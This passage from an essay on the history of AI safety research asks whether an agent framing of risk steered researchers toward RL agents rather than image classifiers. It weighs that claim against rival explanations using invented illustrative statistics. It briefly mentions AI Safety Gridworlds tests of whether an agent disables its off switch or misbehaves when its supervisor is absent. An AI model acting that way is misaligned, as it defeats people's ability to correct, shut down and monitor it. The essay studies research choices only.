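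Defining the community by its vocabulary has the same drawback. Richard Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, recalls that alignment researchers and machine-learning researchers had trouble talking to each other because their basic concepts differed. His examples of alignment concepts include corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) and mesa-optimizers (trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective). These mostly concern systems with goals, so few of the people who used them before 2020 probably worked only on classifiers.

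A definition based on researchers' aims avoids the circularity, because people whose main goal is to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI can study any topic. A social definition, based on who wrote to, worked with and argued with whom, also avoids it. Ngo thinks "AI safety" is now useful mainly as the name of a social cluster.

With either definition, the fairest procedure would be to fix the list of members before looking at what they studied. For example, one could list everyone who had publicly made advanced AI their main concern by the end of 2015, then see what they worked on over the next four years. Nobody seems to have done this. The list would include Steinhardt and Christiano, but Olah would be a difficult case because the earliest firm evidence of his interest in safety comes from 2016.

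### Comparing people with and without the framing

A defender of the claim can also use researchers without an agent framing as a comparison group. They could study whatever interested them, and many chose image classifiers. Researchers with the framing had the same tools and read about the same breakthroughs, but ran their first experiments mostly on RL agents. If the groups were otherwise alike, the framing probably explains why they studied different systems.

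This is the only one of the four arguments in which the classifier research could support the claim. The table sorts some of the people involved by what they studied and whether they framed the risk in terms of agents.

| | Image classifiers | RL agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framing | Steinhardt, Christiano, possibly Hendrycks | Leike, Legg, Christiano, Saunders, Russell and Gleave |
| No known agent framing | Szegedy, Biggio, Mądry, Zeiler, Fergus, Goodfellow | Kohli, Uesato (before 2020), Huang, Papernot, Goodfellow |

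Christiano and Goodfellow appear in both rows because each did both kinds of work. Christiano is listed under classifiers only because of the contest with birds and bicycles. Olah doesn't fit either row well, since he accepted that RL agents were especially dangerous but hoped people would build something else.

Leike and Mądry fit the defender's pattern, but comparing them can't show what caused it, because they differed in teachers, employers and mathematical training as well as in framing. The researchers who break the pattern are more informative. Steinhardt had at least a tentative agent framing and still chose classifiers, so the framing didn't rule out that choice. Kohli's group compared AI safety to keeping a bridge up and still looked for catastrophic failures in RL agents, so a researcher could take up that subject without the agent framing.

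The exceptions also have a large effect on any measure of how strong the pattern is. Suppose that 20 researchers had the framing, of whom 15 studied RL agents and 5 studied classifiers. Another 200 didn't have it, of whom 60 studied RL agents and 140 studied classifiers. (All these numbers are invented.) The odds ratio, a standard measure of association, is

(15 × 140) / (5 × 60) = 7,

so the odds of choosing RL are seven times as high for people with the framing. Another dozen researchers like Mądry would raise the ratio only to 7.6. Five more like Steinhardt would cut it to 3.5. How one classifies Hendrycks therefore matters much more than how many papers on ε-balls one can find.

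The result also depends on who is counted. Most people who trained RL agents in those years had no particular interest in safety, and neither did most people who trained classifiers. If counting everyone who had taught a network to play games raised the 60 to 600, the ratio would fall to 0.7, and the framing would seem to put people off RL. Adding everyone who had trained a classifier would raise the ratio again. The fairest comparison probably includes only people who studied how networks fail or how they work inside, but that boundary is also open to dispute.

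### The success of deep RL

The main rival explanation is that researchers took up RL because of its successes with Atari games and Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and the preference paper and *AI Safety Gridworlds* both came out the following year. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* says RL was the dominant paradigm around 2019 and cites AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned Go without studying human games.

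Xuan's 2020 post might seem to be direct testimony for this explanation. It listed five habits of thought among alignment researchers:

- storing knowledge in the weights of neural networks rather than in symbols
- learning from data rather than by reasoning or planning
- treating people as if they were maximizing a reward
- treating rationality as the maximization of expected utility
- judging actions by their outcomes.

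Xuan originally wrote that recent successes in deep RL had strongly influenced the first three. Shah commented on the post that he would credit deep learning in general. Xuan replied that this was the intended meaning and corrected the text.

The correction matters because deep learning had succeeded with images, starting with AlexNet, before it succeeded with agents. Deep learning's success can explain why alignment researchers moved from pure mathematics to neural networks, but a researcher who simply wanted to use whatever worked could have picked classifiers. Deep RL's successes might still have led them to choose agents, since those successes were newer and looked more like progress towards general intelligence, but Xuan's corrected post doesn't support that explanation.

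Xuan also didn't attribute the habit closest to the disputed claim, that of treating rationality as the maximization of expected utility, to deep learning. Xuan's other explanation for the field's narrowness was the influence of its founders, many of whom came from effective altruism and the community around LessWrong. Xuan's account allows for both causes, but it is one researcher's impression and doesn't test how much either mattered.

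Shah thought alignment researchers should work on deep learning, the dominant approach, and be ready to switch, because there were so few of them and they had so little idea of what might replace it. Xuan was more worried about the influence of fashion. At a large AI conference in 2019, most of the audience at a debate voted against continuing to focus mainly on machine learning, but most of the conference's papers were about it. Someone suggested, to some laughter, that people wrote those papers because they would get published. If researchers often work on subjects they don't think deserve so much attention, their choice of subject is weak evidence of how they think about risk.

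Ngo gives a different reason to doubt that RL experiments came from the theory of utility maximizers. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* says that machine-learning researchers expected people to give an agent its goal by setting a reward function, and that even the idea of instructing an AI in ordinary language fitted badly with that expectation. Alignment researchers who wanted machine-learning researchers to understand them therefore had reason to talk about agents and rewards. On this account, the focus on agents came partly from machine learning itself.

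Later work on human feedback also supports the rival explanation. According to *What just happened?*, it began with agents in toy environments and soon moved to language models. If an agent framing had determined what researchers experimented on, they should have been slower to leave simulated robots and Atari. Ngo thinks the language-model papers differ little from what someone who only wanted more capable AI would have written. A defender of the claim could answer that these researchers still trained the language models by RL, and that they studied whichever systems they expected to become dangerous agents. Both replies have some force, so the move is evidence, though not decisive, against the view that the agent framing strongly steered the research.

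The success of deep RL explains why Leike and colleagues could test two good algorithms in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, but not why they tested whether an agent would disable its off switch or misbehave when its supervisor was absent. Those problems came from writing about advanced agents, and someone merely excited by AlphaGo probably wouldn't have chosen them. The claim therefore seems better at explaining which problems people posed than which kind of network they used.

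### Training and employers

People with the framing also tended to have different jobs from people without it. Suppose some of the 220 invented researchers worked at a laboratory that specialized in reinforcement learning.

| Employer | Chose RL, with the framing | Chose RL, without the framing |
|---|---|---|
| RL laboratory | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Elsewhere | 1 of 4 | 46 of 184 |
| Total | 15 of 20 (75%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

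Overall, people with the framing choose RL two and a half times as often as people without it. But both groups choose it 87.5% of the time at the RL laboratory and 25% of the time elsewhere, so the framing makes no difference to what people study once they have a job. The totals differ only because most people with the framing work at the RL laboratory.

DeepMind may have had this kind of effect. Ngo, who joined in 2018, remembers that the few people there who thought seriously about AGI believed an AI would need a body, even if only a virtual one, to develop general intelligence. Shane Legg had set up a team that trained AIs to control characters in simulated worlds, and for a while it was building a huge virtual world called Gaia. As far as Ngo recalls, even the people working on language around 2018 and 2019 did so in environments like games. Ngo, Leike and Miljan Martic did some of this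 work. A safety researcher who joined DeepMind would have been surrounded by work on RL agents, regardless of what they had read.

But the framing could also have influenced researchers through their employer. Legg had worried about AGI and trained in the theory of ideal agents before he co-founded DeepMind. If a picture of intelligence as the pursuit of goals helped to shape DeepMind, and DeepMind then shaped what its safety researchers did, comparing only people at the same laboratory would hide the framing's influence. Someone might also have chosen DeepMind because they already thought advanced AI would be an agent.

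Changes of employer can help show which mattered more. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021, and human feedback on language models became central to the alignment work there. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start DeepMind's first large language model, which suggests that researchers can also change what a laboratory works on. Both moves came after the success of GPT-2, so the effect of the employer is hard to separate from that of the technology.

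Researchers' training raises the same difficulty. Ngo says that DeepMind's AGI safety team had trouble recruiting and mainly hired people without traditional backgrounds in machine learning. These hires had fewer habits to unlearn, but they were also less likely to know computer vision, which could explain why few of them studied image classifiers. Kolter, who trained in robot control, is an exception among the classifier researchers.

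### The same evidence under two definitions of the core

A Bayesian calculation shows how much depends on who belongs to the core. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that agent framings strongly steered the core community. They then learn about all the classifier research up to 2019, including who did it. If that evidence had probability A if the claim is true and B if it is false, their new confidence should be

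0.5 × A / (0.5 × A + 0.5 × B) = A / (A + B).

If the core is defined narrowly, as MIRI and its closest collaborators, almost all the classifier research came from outsiders, who would have done much the same work whether or not the claim is true. If it is defined widely, as everyone who had made catastrophe from advanced AI a main concern, several members chose to work on classifiers, which is less likely if the framing strongly influenced them. These judgments of likelihood are not based on data.

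| Definition of the core | Use of the classifier research | A | B | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Outsiders' work, not relevant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Narrow | Comparison group | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Wide | Partly members' own work | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% |

People can thus conclude that the same papers support the claim, weaken it or have no bearing on it, without making an arithmetic error. They are also assessing different claims. A strong effect on everyone worried about advanced AI is a bolder hypothesis than a strong effect on MIRI's circle, so it would be reasonable to start with less than 50% confidence in the bolder one.

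Confidence rises to 60% only if B is well below A. But training, employers and the success of deep RL could have produced the same contrast between the groups even if the framing had no effect. The more important someone thinks those factors were, the closer B should be to A. If B is 0.8, the new confidence is only 53%.

The wide definition can lead to a different error, counting each exception as independent evidence against the claim. The real exceptions weren't independent. Steinhardt supervised Hendrycks, both wrote with Tom Brown, and Brown organized the contest with Christiano, so one person's interest in classifiers may help to explain another's. If five members had studied classifiers and each was wrongly treated as independent evidence that halved the odds of the claim, confidence would fall from 50% to 3%.
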